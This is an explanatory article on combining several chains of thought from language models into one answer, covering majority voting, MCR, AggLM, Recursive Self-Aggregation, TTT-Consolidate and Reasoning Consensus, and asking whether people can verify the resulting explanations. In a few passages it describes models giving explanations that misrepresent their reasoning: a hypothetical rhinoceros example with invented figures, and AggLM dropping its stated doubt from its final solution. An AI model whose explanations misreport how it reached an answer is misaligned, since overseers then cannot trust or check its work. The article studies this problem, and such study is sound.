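# Combining several chains of thought into one answer, and whether people can verify the explanation

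## Chains of thought, majority voting, and what voting throws away

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. If a user asks it the same hard question five times, it will usually write five different lines of reasoning, which may end in different answers. The usual way to combine them is to return the most common final answer, which leaves the reasoning unused. In a newer family of methods, a model or procedure called the aggregator takes useful steps from several attempts and produces one answer with one explanation. Developers of these methods hope to get more correct answers and explanations that a person can check. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) claim both benefits for their method in *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought*. The two claims need different kinds of evidence,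 since a benchmark can score answers without anyone reading an explanation.

### Why the same model writes different chains

A chain of thought, or chain for short, is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Some papers call it a trace or a trajectory. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They got models to write chains by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In one of their illustrations, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the examples in the prompt gave only answers, the model replied 27. When they included reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Models now sold as reasoning models write such steps without any examples.

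At each position in the text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so in principle it gives the same chain every time. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest candidates. If the model gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

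$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$ the probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16, and as $T$ approaches zero the more likely token's probability approaches 1. At any temperature above zero, the model sometimes picks the less likely token. It then predicts the rest of the text partly from that token, so one unusual word early on can lead the chain to a different sub-question or a different fact.

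Chains of thought can differ widely on multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more separate facts. One that Yoran and colleagues use asks for the home city of a musician whose debut album has the same title as Alfred Hitchcock's 1959 film. A solver has to find the film, then the album and its musician, then the city, and the question's wording sets out those steps. Other questions leave the steps unstated. StrategyQA, a collection of yes/no questions of this kind, includes "Can Arnold Schwarzenegger deadlift an adult Black rhinoceros?" Answering it requires the animal's weight and the most Schwarzenegger has lifted, though the question mentions neither, and two chains may well break it down differently.

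### Counting the answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced majority voting over chains under the name self-consistency. The procedure samples $m$ chains, reads off the final answer $a_i$ of each, and returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if chain $i$ ended in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for $a$. The answer with the most votes wins, even if its share is below half. The formula does not include the reasoning in each chain, which Wang and colleagues write as $r_i$.

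Voting over 40 chains per question raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large model of the time, from 56.5% with a single greedy chain to 74.4% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the chain. The best version reached 74.1%, no better than a plain count. The model assigned similar probabilities to its chains, so the weights did little to separate good solutions from bad ones.

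A small calculation shows why a count can help at all. Take a yes/no question and five independent chains, each right with probability $p$. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}.$$

For $p = 0.6$ the terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to about 68%. For $p = 0.4$ the total is about 32%. Voting amplifies the model's existing tendency, and more votes amplify it further. With fifteen chains the totals are 79% and 21%.

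Voting can work better on questions with many possible answers, because wrong chains can disagree with one another. If $p$ stays at 0.4 and no two wrong chains give the same answer, two correct chains are enough to win, and the vote is right about 66% of the time instead of 32%. Wang and colleagues assume something weaker, that correct chains agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones do. Their results fit this assumption reasonably well. An early GPT-3 model that solved 14.6% of GSM8K problems with one chain solved 23.4% with voting. On a coin-flip task with two possible answers, voting moved the small model UL2-20B from 50.4%, which is about chance, to 50.5%.

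The calculation's weak point is its assumption that chains err independently. Chains from one model share its training and prompt, so a false belief in one is likely to appear in others. An average accuracy can hide this. For example, a model might be right 60% of the time overall on yes/no questions, but each chain might be right with probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half. A majority vote over five chains raises accuracy to 99% on the easy half and lowers it to 16% on the hard half. The average is then 58%, slightly worse than a single chain.

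Figures from Yoran and colleagues also suggest that chains share errors. On StrategyQA, a single greedy chain was right 69.3% of the time and a vote over five chains was right 72.2% of the time. If all five chains had been 69.3% accurate with independent errors, the vote would have been right about 83% of the time. This comparison is rough because four of the five chains were sampled, and they observed that sampled chains were less accurate than the greedy one. But for independent errors to explain the result, the sampled chains' accuracy would have to be as low as about 60%, so shared errors probably explain a good part of the shortfall.

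### What the count leaves out

StrategyQA contains the question "Did Brad Peyton need to know about seismology?" Yoran and colleagues show three chains for it, and the majority answer is "No", which the dataset marks as wrong. Yet the steps of the three chains contain most of what a reader needs for "Yes":

- seismology is the study of earthquakes;
- *San Andreas* is a film;
- Brad Peyton is a film director and writer.

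Peyton directed *San Andreas*, which is about a catastrophic earthquake in California. None of the facts settles the question alone. The definition of seismology appears in only one chain, which ended in "No". That answer won the vote, but voting still discarded this useful step because it counted only the chain's final answer.

The authors picked this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The label is also open to dispute, because a director could hire a seismologist and stay ignorant. Still, some independent evidence suggests that chains with wrong answers are often mostly sound. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which LaMDA 137B, another model of that period, got a GSM8K problem wrong. They judged 46% of these almost correct, apart from a slip such as a miscalculation or one missing step. A vote treats such a chain the same as one based on a misunderstanding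 of the problem. It is unclear whether the share would be similar for factual questions or later models.

Voting also requires that different chains can reach the same answer. Wang and colleagues state that their method applies only where the final answer comes from a fixed set, though they suggest extending it to open text if someone can define when two answers agree. Numerical estimates may not meet this requirement. If five chains estimate how many high fives LeBron James has given or received, they may produce five different numbers, and none wins the vote. The calculation above showed that voting works better when wrong answers are scattered, but here reasonable answers are scattered too. On Fermi, a dataset of such estimation problems, Yoran and colleagues measured 38.3% for both a five-chain vote and a single chain.

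Majority voting also doesn't produce an explanation to show the reader. Suppose three of five chains conclude "Yes", each for a different reason, and one of the reasons is false. The system returns "Yes" because most chains did, but none of the chains describes the vote. A developer could display one of the three winning chains, but might pick the one with the false reason. Even among 50 chains that reached the right answer, Wei and colleagues found two that had done so by coincidence. The missing explanation is one reason Yoran and colleagues replace the vote with Multi-Chain Reasoning, in which another model receives the steps of all the chains and writes the answer together with a combined explanation.

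### Faithfulness, reader agreement and verifiability

The quality of a combined explanation depends on its purpose, and the literature uses overlapping terms for different qualities. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what actually determined the model's answer. *Reader agreement* is how often a person who has only the question and the explanation reaches the same answer as the model. *Verifiability* is how much the explanation helps a reader judge correctly whether the answer is right.

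Yoran and colleagues judge an explanation's "faithfulness" by whether a person who reads it would give the same answer as the model. Reader agreement is worth measuring, but it doesn't test what led the model to its answer or whether readers catch mistakes.

The rhinoceros question shows how the properties come apart. Suppose a model answers "Yes", wrongly, because every example in its prompt happened to end in "Yes". It then writes that an adult black rhinoceros weighs 300 kg, that Schwarzenegger has lifted 320 kg, and that he could therefore lift the animal. A reader who takes both figures on trust will also say "Yes", so reader agreement is perfect. The explanation is unfaithful, because the weights had no part in the answer. It is also bad for verification, since it leads the reader to accept an error. (A black rhinoceros weighs roughly a tonne.)

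If the model instead writes the true weight, 1,000 kg, but still concludes "Yes", the reader will answer "No". This disagreement shows that the reader has caught the mistake. A faithful explanation would not have ensured this. If the model had actually used a weight of 300 kg for the rhinoceros to reach its answer, its explanation would accurately record the computation but mislead the reader just as much. Conversely, a reader can check a mathematical proof line by line even if its author found the theorem some other way.

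High reader agreement is therefore not enough to show that people can verify answers. At 100% agreement, readers who relied on the explanation alone would accept every answer, right or wrong. A test of verifiability has to include wrong answers and record whether readers reject them. Faithfulness needs a separate test of what changes the model's answer. Wei and colleagues described the chain of thought as a window into the model's behaviour, but added that fully characterizing the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

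### What users of current reasoning models see

Most leading commercial products of 2026 never show the user the raw chain. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation that covers Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, no setting returns it. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes. By default, those two models and most other recent ones return no summary, only an empty field and an encrypted copy of the chain that the developer cannot read. Several of them may refuse requests to reveal their reasoning in the response itself.

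The GPT-5.5 edition of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which the company does not expose the raw reasoning and provides a summary only if the developer asks for one. OpenAI's earlier guide for o3 and o4-mini, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, gives safety as the reason for not exposing the raw reasoning. Google's documentation for the Gemini 3 series describes optional "thought summaries" and says that only the summary is output.

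*Thinking Mode*, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes an interface that returns the chain itself in a field next to the answer. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, also make the raw chain available. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host these models to include the chain in the response unless the request excludes it. The guide notes that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

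These restrictions matter little for majority voting, which uses only final answers, but an aggregator needs the steps. An outside developer using a hosted Claude, GPT or Gemini model can give the aggregator summaries, or any working shown in the visible reply, but not the reasoning that preceded the reply. Sampling is also harder to control. Anthropic's recent models reject any temperature other than the default, and DeepSeek's thinking mode accepts a temperature setting but ignores it. Repeated requests can still produce different chains, but a researcher using these models can't set the temperature to 0.7, as Wang and colleagues did with PaLM, or request a greedy chain as the baseline.

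## Aggregators that read all the chains and write one answer

Yoran and colleagues built Multi-Chain Reasoning (MCR) in 2023 around code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that wrote its steps as ordinary output, so an aggregator could read them. They use one prompt to have the model write the chains and another to have it act as the aggregator, which they call the "meta-reasoner". The meta-reasoner reads the chains and writes an explanation followed by an answer. Other researchers have since changed what the aggregator reads, and some train a model specially for the job. In TTT-Consolidate, a 2026 method, the prompt no longer contains the chains when the model answers.

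### How MCR writes its chains

A chain in MCR is a list of triples $(q_i, e_i, a_i)$: an intermediate question, a piece of evidence and an intermediate answer. The system builds the list in a loop:

1. A decomposition model reads the original question and the steps so far, and writes an intermediate question $q_i$.
2. A retriever sends $q_i$ to Google Search, with Wikipedia's address in front of it, and returns the top result as the evidence $e_i$.
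3. The decomposition model reads the evidence and writes an intermediate answer $a_i$.
4. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another question.

One worked example in the prompt is about the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The first intermediate question is who directed it, and the search result names Xawery Żuławski. The second is who his mother is, and the intermediate answer is Małgorzata Braunek, but her name doesn't appear in the search result printed for that question. The example therefore demonstrates giving an answer that the evidence doesn't contain. This is risky because when the retriever finds nothing relevant, the model may make up a false intermediate answer, which then goes to the aggregator.

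MCR runs this loop five times, once with greedy decoding and four times with sampling at temperature 0.7. Chains average about two intermediate questions. A differently worded question can bring up a different search result, so the chains can differ in their evidence as well as their reasoning.

### From five chains to one explanation

The system now drops the evidence and each chain's stated final answer. It lists the remaining question-answer pairs, one per line, as the context for the meta-reasoner. The published prompts don't mark which chain each line came from.

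This step keeps some information about the vote. Repeated lines stay in the list, so a model could still favour a statement because several chains made it. In a worked example about which of two film directors died first, each director's date of death appears three times. The list may also contain a chain's conclusion, as its last intermediate answer. If the question is where Douglas Leiterman's wife was born, the line saying that Beryl Fox was born in Winnipeg already gives the answer.

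The meta-reasoner's prompt has an instruction to answer step by step, or "Unknown" if unsure, then six to ten worked examples, then the new question with its context. One of the examples comes from FEVEROUS, a dataset of claims that each require checking several facts. The claim has two parts: Robert Broderip spent his whole life in London, and he composed a good deal of music in the early nineteenth century. The context includes these statements:

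- Broderip was an English organist and composer;
- he lived in Bristol all his life;
- he lived during the nineteenth century;
- he wrote music during the latter part of the eighteenth century.

The model explanation is that Broderip lived in Bristol all his life, not in London, so the answer is "No". One false part makes the whole claim false. The explanation doesn't mention that the context also contradicts the part about when he composed.

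For a false claim, the explanation lists one or more of the false parts with a correction. Yoran and colleagues chose this format for its accuracy. When they had the model list the true parts as well, accuracy on FEVEROUS fell from 69.4% to 66.4%. They suspected that repeating many true facts pushed the model towards "Yes" even when one part of the claim was false. However, the shorter format can leave the explanation of a true claim empty, because there is nothing to correct, so they had to go back to the longer format to compare explanations with chains on this dataset.

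The context can also contain contradictions. In another worked example, about Catherine of Pomerania's father-in-law, the chains disagree on which of several men named John was her husband. The example's explanation names one and doesn't mention the others. MCR did the same on a test question about Eliezer Ben-Yehuda's father. One line of the context gave the father as Abraham and another as Yehuda Leib. The meta-reasoner wrote that he was Abraham, while the dataset's answer is Yehuda Leib. A reader who sees only this explanation can't tell that the chains disagreed, which even a vote count would have shown.

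The standard meta-reasoner in MCR reads the intermediate answers without their sources, although evidence sentences might have helped it settle such conflicts. A variant that reads the retrieved evidence instead of the intermediate answers was less accurate on five of the seven datasets, perhaps because many search results were only loosely relevant.

### Picking one response, or rewriting them all

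*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) samples several responses, usually eight, and lists them in a prompt. The model then only has to choose the response most consistent with the others. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) prints an adapted version of the prompt, which tells the model to choose "based on majority consensus" and give the number of its choice.

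Unlike majority voting, the method doesn't require answers to match exactly. In one example from Chen and colleagues, each response gives a different list of names, and the model picks the one whose names appear most often in the other lists. The user gets a complete response with reasoning that leads to the stated answer, which a vote doesn't provide. But the system discards every other response, including any useful steps, and nothing in the chosen text shows that it was selected for agreeing with the others.

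Consistency also differs from correctness. On mathematics problems, the model's choice matched the majority vote more often than it matched the right answer, so the method mostly approximates the vote. With sixteen responses instead of eight, the choices matched the vote less often and accuracy on GSM8K fell. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the model handles long prompts poorly and counts imperfectly. Shuffling the responses made little difference.

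*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) introduced Mixture-of-Agents, a method in which models rewrite one another's work. As *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025) defines it, the first layer consists of several models, called proposers, that each answer the user's prompt. Every model in a later layer reads the prompt and all the responses from the layer before it, then writes its own. The last layer is a single aggregator, whose response goes to the user. The models usually differ, but in a variant called Self-MoA one strong model supplies all the samples. The Mixture-of-Agents developers got clearly worse results when they had the aggregator model pick one of the proposers' responses than when it wrote a new one.

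Rewriting lets the final text combine points from several responses, but each layer passes on only its own output. If a model in the first layer finds the key step and every model in the second layer leaves it out, the aggregator never receives it. *VeriMoA* (2025), which applies the approach to hardware design, calls this a critical limitation because hallucination or weak aggregation can lose a valuable solution between layers. *ReM-MoA* (2026) keeps a selection of earlier attempts available, each with a score from 1 to 10 and a reviewer's reasons. The proposers have to learn from both the good and the bad attempts.

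### AggLM: rewarding the right answer

All these aggregators rely on instructions and examples in a prompt. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) instead trained an aggregator, using a method they call AggLM. They started from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

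Let $x$ be a mathematics problem with the known answer $y^*$. A separate solution model writes $m = 8$ solutions $y_1, \dots, y_m$. The aggregator, whose weights are $\phi$, reads the problem and the solutions and writes a new solution $\tilde{y}$. Leaving aside a small penalty for drifting away from the original model, the training objective is

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_{1:m},\,y^*)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y} \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{1:m})} \big[\mathbb{1}(\tilde{y} = y^*)\big].$$

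The indicator is 1 if the new solution ends in the known answer and 0 otherwise. The two expectations average this reward over the training problems and the solutions the aggregator might write for each. The goal of training is to find the weights that give the highest share of right answers.

The update rule, GRPO, compares outputs for the same problem. The aggregator writes eight of them with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_8$, and each gets the score

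$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes outputs with positive scores more likely and outputs with negative scores less likely. If two of the eight outputs are correct, each correct one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the scores are zero and the aggregator learns nothing from the reward on that problem.

Zhao and colleagues call a training example hard if the most common answer among the eight solutions is wrong, and easy otherwise. Training only on hard examples makes rewards rare. But their unfiltered data had 2.7 easy examples for every hard one, so an aggregator that always copied the most common answer would have been rewarded 73% of the time. They kept all the hard examples and added half as many easy ones, which lowers that rate to 33%. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the aggregator trained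 on this mixture scored 50.0%, compared with 46.7% when trained on all the data and 44.9% with no training.

The reward covers only the final answer, so a wrong step in the explanation is not penalized. Both of the successful outputs that Zhao and colleagues print contain a wrong step. In the first, AggLM found the correct answer, 510, although all eight solutions were wrong. The answer depends on the area of a triangle. AggLM's solution gives the corners as $A = (-1,-1,77)$, $B = (25,25,25)$ and $C = (-1,38,38)$, then states that the vector from $A$ to $B$ is $(26,-13,-13)$. Subtracting the coordinates gives $(26,26,-52)$. The stated numbers belong to the vector from $C$ to $B$. The other vector has its starting point wrong in the same way, so the area is still correct.

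In the second problem, a person makes up an amount from 25-, 10- and 1-cent coins by always taking the largest coin that fits. The task is to count the amounts for which this method uses as few coins as possible. One of the eight solutions had the right answer, 610, and AggLM adopted it. AggLM's explanation is that the method fails when the remainder after the 25-cent coins could be made from fewer 10-cent and 1-cent coins. This is wrong for 32 cents, where the remainder is 7 and always takes seven coins. The method fails there because 32 cents takes eight coins with the 25-cent coin and only five without it. A reader who checks the steps may therefore find errors even when the answer is right, though two hand-picked outputs can't establish how common such errors are.

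The written solution can also hide uncertainty. In its preliminary reasoning on the triangle problem, AggLM wrote that it was not sure, and that 508, the answer in one of the eight solutions, might be correct after all. The solution that follows does not mention this doubt.

### Recursive Self-Aggregation: merging in rounds

AggLM puts all eight solutions in one prompt. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, use more chains than that but show the model only a few at a time. Their method starts with a population $\mathcal{P}_1$ of $N$ chains, all from the same model. In each round $t$ it draws $N$ random subsets $S_i^{(t)}$ of $K$ chains, and the model merges each subset into a new chain:

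$$\tau_i^{(t+1)} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid S_i^{(t)}, x), \qquad S_i^{(t)} \subseteq \mathcal{P}_t, \quad |S_i^{(t)}| = K.$$

Here $\tau_i^{(t+1)}$ is the $i$-th chain of the next population, which replaces the old one. After the last round, the system returns a random member of the population or takes a vote. The experiments returned a random member so that the final selection could not account for good results.

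Information spreads quickly in this scheme. In one experiment with $N = 16$ chains and subsets of $K = 4$, a chain could combine material from four originals after one round and, in principle, from all sixteen after two, though no prompt contained more than four chains. The chance that a given chain appears in none of the sixteen subsets is $(3/4)^{16}$, or about 1%, so the model reads nearly every chain at least once. It may still drop a chain's one useful step. Venkatraman and colleagues expect the population to become more uniform from round to round as errors drop out. Reasoning that recurs in many chains can also crowd out the alternatives, and they keep $N$ large relative to $K$ to slow this down.

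With $K = 1$, the method reduces to self-refinement, in which a model repeatedly revises a single solution. The model needs no special training, but ordinary reinforcement learning on single solutions can make it worse at merging. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore also train the model on prompts that contain $K$ candidate chains and reward it for a correct merged solution, much as in AggLM.

### TTT-Consolidate: storing the chains in weights

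Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* that models use long prompts poorly and that information stored in a model's weights is more reliable. For each new question, their method, TTT-Consolidate, briefly trains a LoRA adapter on the chains. The adapter is a comparatively small set of extra weights attached to the main model, which stays unchanged.

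The inner loop does this training. Let $R_1, \dots, R_m$ be the chains for question $x$, let $\theta$ be the fixed weights of the main model, and let $\phi$ be the weights of the adapter. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inner}}(\phi) = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{t} \log p_{\theta \oplus \phi}\big(R_{k,t} \mid x, R_{k,<t}\big),$$

where $R_{k,t}$ is the $t$-th token of chain $k$, $R_{k,<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\theta \oplus \phi$ is the main model with the adapter attached. The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to every token of every chain. The adapter starts from weights $\phi^{(0)}$ and takes $S$ small steps that reduce the loss:

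$$\phi^{(s)} = \phi^{(s-1)} - \alpha \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_{\text{inner}}\big(\phi^{(s-1)}\big), \qquad s = 1, \dots, S.$$

The gradient $\nabla_\phi$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of each step.

On its own, this would teach the model to repeat the chains, mistakes included. The outer loop is there to prevent that. It runs once, before anyone uses the system, and looks for a good starting point $\phi^{(0)}$. For each training question, Wu and colleagues have a worked solution $w$ from a much stronger model. They choose the starting weights by

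$$\min_{\phi^{(0)}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,R,\,w)} \Big[ -\sum_{t} \log p_{\theta \oplus \phi^{(S)}}\big(w_t \mid x, w_{<t}\big) \Big].$$

This loss is small when the model, after its $S$ steps on the chains, assigns a high probability to the good solution. Since $\phi^{(S)}$ depends on $\phi^{(0)}$, training can trace an error in the final solution back through the steps and adjust the adapter's starting weights. After this training, a few steps on flawed chains should still lead the model towards a sound solution. A second version uses a reward for correct answers in the outer loop, as AggLM does. Accuracy fell sharply when Wu and colleagues removed the outer loop and started from an untrained adapter.

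For a new question, only the inner loop runs. The model then answers from a prompt that contains the question and an instruction to reason from its memory of the numbered records. The prompt does not include the text of those records.

### What a reader can lay beside the explanation

MCR's context is a short list of plain statements, so a person can look there for the source of each sentence in the explanation. Someone who did this for Ben-Yehuda would find the second father immediately. Yoran and colleagues automated a similar comparison, looking for explanations with one sentence that appeared in exactly one chain and another that came from a different chain. They found these for 20% of StrategyQA questions and 25% of Fermi questions, although most of those they read closely paraphrased a single chain. A match shows where the model could have found a statement, but doesn't prove that the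 statement determined the answer.

The same comparison takes more work for AggLM, whose prompt contains eight full solutions. It takes even more for Recursive Self-Aggregation, where the final chain is merged from four chains, each of which was merged from four others. A developer who saved every round could trace a step back to the original chains, but few readers would have the patience to do it.

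TTT-Consolidate encodes the chains in an adapter, so a reader can't trace the answer back to particular chains. A developer can still save the chains and print them beside the answer, and a reader can look for overlap. But when the model wrote its answer, the chains were available to it only as small changes spread over many numbers, which nobody can read as statements. If a step in the solution also appears in chain 3, the model may have learned it from chain 3 or from the outer loop's training, or may have known it already. If the chains contradict each other, no list of lines shows what the model had to choose between. Wu and colleagues had other language models compare solutions with the input chains to see whether TTT-Consolidate had copied them, but such comparisons can't show how the model got from the chains to the solution.

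### Context length and cost

MCR was designed for a model that could handle 8,001 tokens at a time. Its meta-reasoner prompt averages 2,270 tokens, with 1,952 for the instruction and worked examples and about 320 for the question and its five chains. Even though the prompt is well under this limit, Yoran and colleagues cite the limit as a reason not to add more chains directly. One likely reason is that each worked example would also need a longer context to match a fifteen-chain question. To use fifteen chains, the team ran MCR three times on five chains each and took a majority vote over the three answers. The system then has up to three explanations for one answer, which brings back one of the problems with voting.

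Reasoning models write far more. On AIME 2025, solutions from Qwen3-1.7B averaged 10,612 tokens each, most of them preliminary reasoning, so eight solutions would total about 85,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues capped AggLM's training prompts at 16,384 tokens, and they pass on only the solution that the model writes after its preliminary reasoning. Wu and colleagues do the same in their tests when they combine attempts from reasoning models, and half of the resulting texts are shorter than 762 tokens. These aggregators therefore receive only finished write-ups, which leave out any correct approach that a model considered but abandoned before writing up its solution.

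Most of the computation goes into writing the chains, which majority voting also requires. On AIME 2025, AggLM's output averaged 3,157 tokens, adding about 4% to the 85,000 in the chains. In MCR, the one extra call to the meta-reasoner is generally shorter than producing a single chain, because each chain takes several calls. Recursive Self-Aggregation is the exception and takes much more computation. With sixteen chains and ten rounds, the model writes roughly 160 responses to one question.

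TTT-Consolidate answers from a prompt of 156 tokens, compared with about 6,180 for an aggregator that reads eight chains. With equal output limits, it takes 25.2 seconds and the strongest aggregator of that kind takes 25.9. Wu and colleagues report that it is 2.18 times faster, at 25.2 seconds instead of 55.0, but they allowed the aggregator twice as much output, and the times are for each system using its full limit. TTT-Consolidate's peak memory is higher, at 22.0 gigabytes instead of 15.7, because its training steps need extra space.

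The comparison of total computation is similar. In theory, the computation needed to read chains in a prompt grows with the square of their number, while the computation for TTT-Consolidate grows in proportion to it. The measurements go up to sixteen chains, and the squared term has little effect in that range. Doubling the number of chains from eight to sixteen roughly doubled the computation for both methods. TTT-Consolidate needed about a third more throughout, so Wu and colleagues' case for it depends on its accuracy, at least for chains of this length. It also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside developer can't use it with a hosted model that only accepts and returns text.

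### Parallel reasoning in commercial systems

Some companies sell systems that work on several lines of reasoning at once. The best-known is Google's Gemini Deep Think. Wu and colleagues define parallel thinking as sampling several chains and aggregating them into a single answer. Their example is Google DeepMind's July 2025 announcement that Deep Think had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The definition covers every method in this section and majority voting too, so a user can't tell from it whether the final answer won a vote, came from one selected chain or was newly written by combining several.

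Outside researchers can compare such a system's scores and prices with those of their own methods. Venkatraman and colleagues applied Recursive Self-Aggregation to Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper Google model, on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. They report that it scored higher than Gemini 3 Deep Think at about 10% of the cost. The comparison gives little evidence about how Deep Think combines its chains, since two systems can get similar scores in different ways.

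Google returns only summaries of Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning, so the researchers had to merge those instead of the full chains. Accuracy rose from 37.8% to 59.3%, which suggests that summaries can contain enough information for merging to help. But neither the researchers nor the user can read the reasoning behind the merged explanation, so it would be hard to tell a mistake in a summary from a mistake in the reasoning.

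## Merging chains step by step into a graph

In all the methods above, a language model decides which steps to use, and nobody can inspect how it weighed them. Two methods from 2026 give part of this job to a program. A model splits each chain into steps, and the program counts how many chains contain each one. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the counts to choose an answer and to show the reader the best-supported reasoning for it and for competing answers. CRAFT, the method in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses them to discard unusual steps before a model writes a new chain. Both methods assume that correct steps tend to recur across chains and that flawed ones don't.

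### How Reasoning Consensus builds its graph

Reasoning Consensus starts with twelve chains per question, three from each of four open models. The models come from different developers and don't see one another's work. Another model, the extractor, turns each chain into a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Each step is a node, and arrows run to it from the premises it relies on. "Acyclic" means that no step can end up supporting itself. The extractor also labels every step with one of four types:

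- Planning, which decides what to do next;
- Fact, which restates something from the question or common knowledge;
- Reasoning, which draws an intermediate inference;
- Conclusion, which gives the chain's verdict.

The program then has to recognize steps that mean the same thing but are worded differently. An embedding model converts each step into a list of numbers, and steps with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering program groups steps of the same type if their average similarity is at least 0.55, where 1 is the maximum. It never puts two steps from the same chain in one group, so a chain that repeats a step isn't counted twice.

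Similarly worded statements can make different claims, so the extractor model checks each group and splits it where the statements differ in numbers, names or meaning. When Parulekar and colleagues left out this check, the program merged calculations that differed only in their numbers.

Finally, the program merges the arrows. If four chains derive a claim from facts A and B, and three others derive it from fact C, the merged graph has one node for the claim and two premise sets leading to it, {A, B} and {C}. The link from a premise set to the claim is called a hyperedge because it can start from several nodes.

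### Weighting the steps

The *attestation* $\alpha(c)$ of a merged step $c$ is the share of chains that contain it, so a step found in 8 of 12 chains has an attestation of 0.67. For a Fact, this is also its weight $W(c)$. The weight of any other step depends on its premises too:

$$W(c) = \alpha(c)\,\max_{h:\,P \to c} \phi(h), \qquad \phi(h) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} W(p).$$

Here $h$ is a hyperedge from the premise set $P$ to the step, and its strength $\phi(h)$ is the average weight of those premises. If several premise sets lead to the same step, only the strongest counts. Each final answer $y$ has its own node $a_y$, whose attestation is that answer's share of the vote. The program calculates the weights from the facts upwards and returns the answer with the largest weight:

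$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y W(a_y).$$

An invented example shows how this can break a tie. A library lends books for 14 days. Someone borrows a book on 1 March and returns it on 16 March. Was it late? Six of twelve chains end in "Yes" and six in "No". All twelve include the loan period, and ten include the two dates. The next step in five of the "Yes" chains is that 15 days passed, and in two of the "No" chains it is that 14 days passed. The other five chains each continue with steps that appear in no other chain. To keep the example short, each answer follows directly from its deciding step, without a separate Conclusion.

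The two facts have weights of $12/12 = 1$ and $10/12 \approx 0.83$, so the strength of the premise set is about 0.917. The rest is multiplication:

$$
\begin{aligned}
W(\text{15 days}) &= \tfrac{5}{12} \times 0.917 \approx 0.38, & W(\text{Yes}) &= \tfrac{6}{12} \times 0.38 \approx 0.19,\\
W(\text{14 days}) &= \tfrac{2}{12} \times 0.917 \approx 0.15, & W(\text{No}) &= \tfrac{6}{12} \times 0.15 \approx 0.08.
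\end{aligned}
$$

The program returns "Yes", which is correct, but the calculation doesn't check the number of days. If five "No" chains had shared the miscount and only two "Yes" chains had shared the correct count, the weights would have swapped and the program would have returned "No".

Averaging the premises' weights can also hide a weak premise. Suppose an inference requires two facts that every chain states and a doubtful claim with a weight of 0.1. The premise set still has a strength of 0.70, even though the inference fails if the doubtful claim is false.

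### Showing the rival answer

To produce the explanation, the program works backwards from the chosen answer. It selects the strongest set of premises for that answer, then does the same for each premise until only facts remain. Parulekar and colleagues call the result the consensus subgraph, which can combine steps from several chains. In a problem about assigning three people to two tasks, no single chain contained every step of the winning explanation, and two of the seven chains behind one of its steps had reached a different answer.

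The program can do the same for each rival answer. This addresses a problem with MCR, whose explanation gave one name for Ben-Yehuda's father and left out the name that other chains had given. If the two names led to different answers, Reasoning Consensus could show the reasoning for both, with the number of chains supporting each step.

One of the paper's examples is a tax-law question about whether Alice is related to Bob under a rule that covers the children of a taxpayer's brother or sister. Alice is the daughter of Bob's brother, so the answer is yes. Eight of the twelve chains answered no because they treated Alice, rather than Bob, as the taxpayer. Both majority voting and Reasoning Consensus returned the wrong answer, but the graph narrows the dispute to one step. Three chains include the statement that Bob is Alice's uncle, and four include the statement that Alice is the daughter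 of Bob's brother. A reader can resolve the dispute by checking who the taxpayer is.

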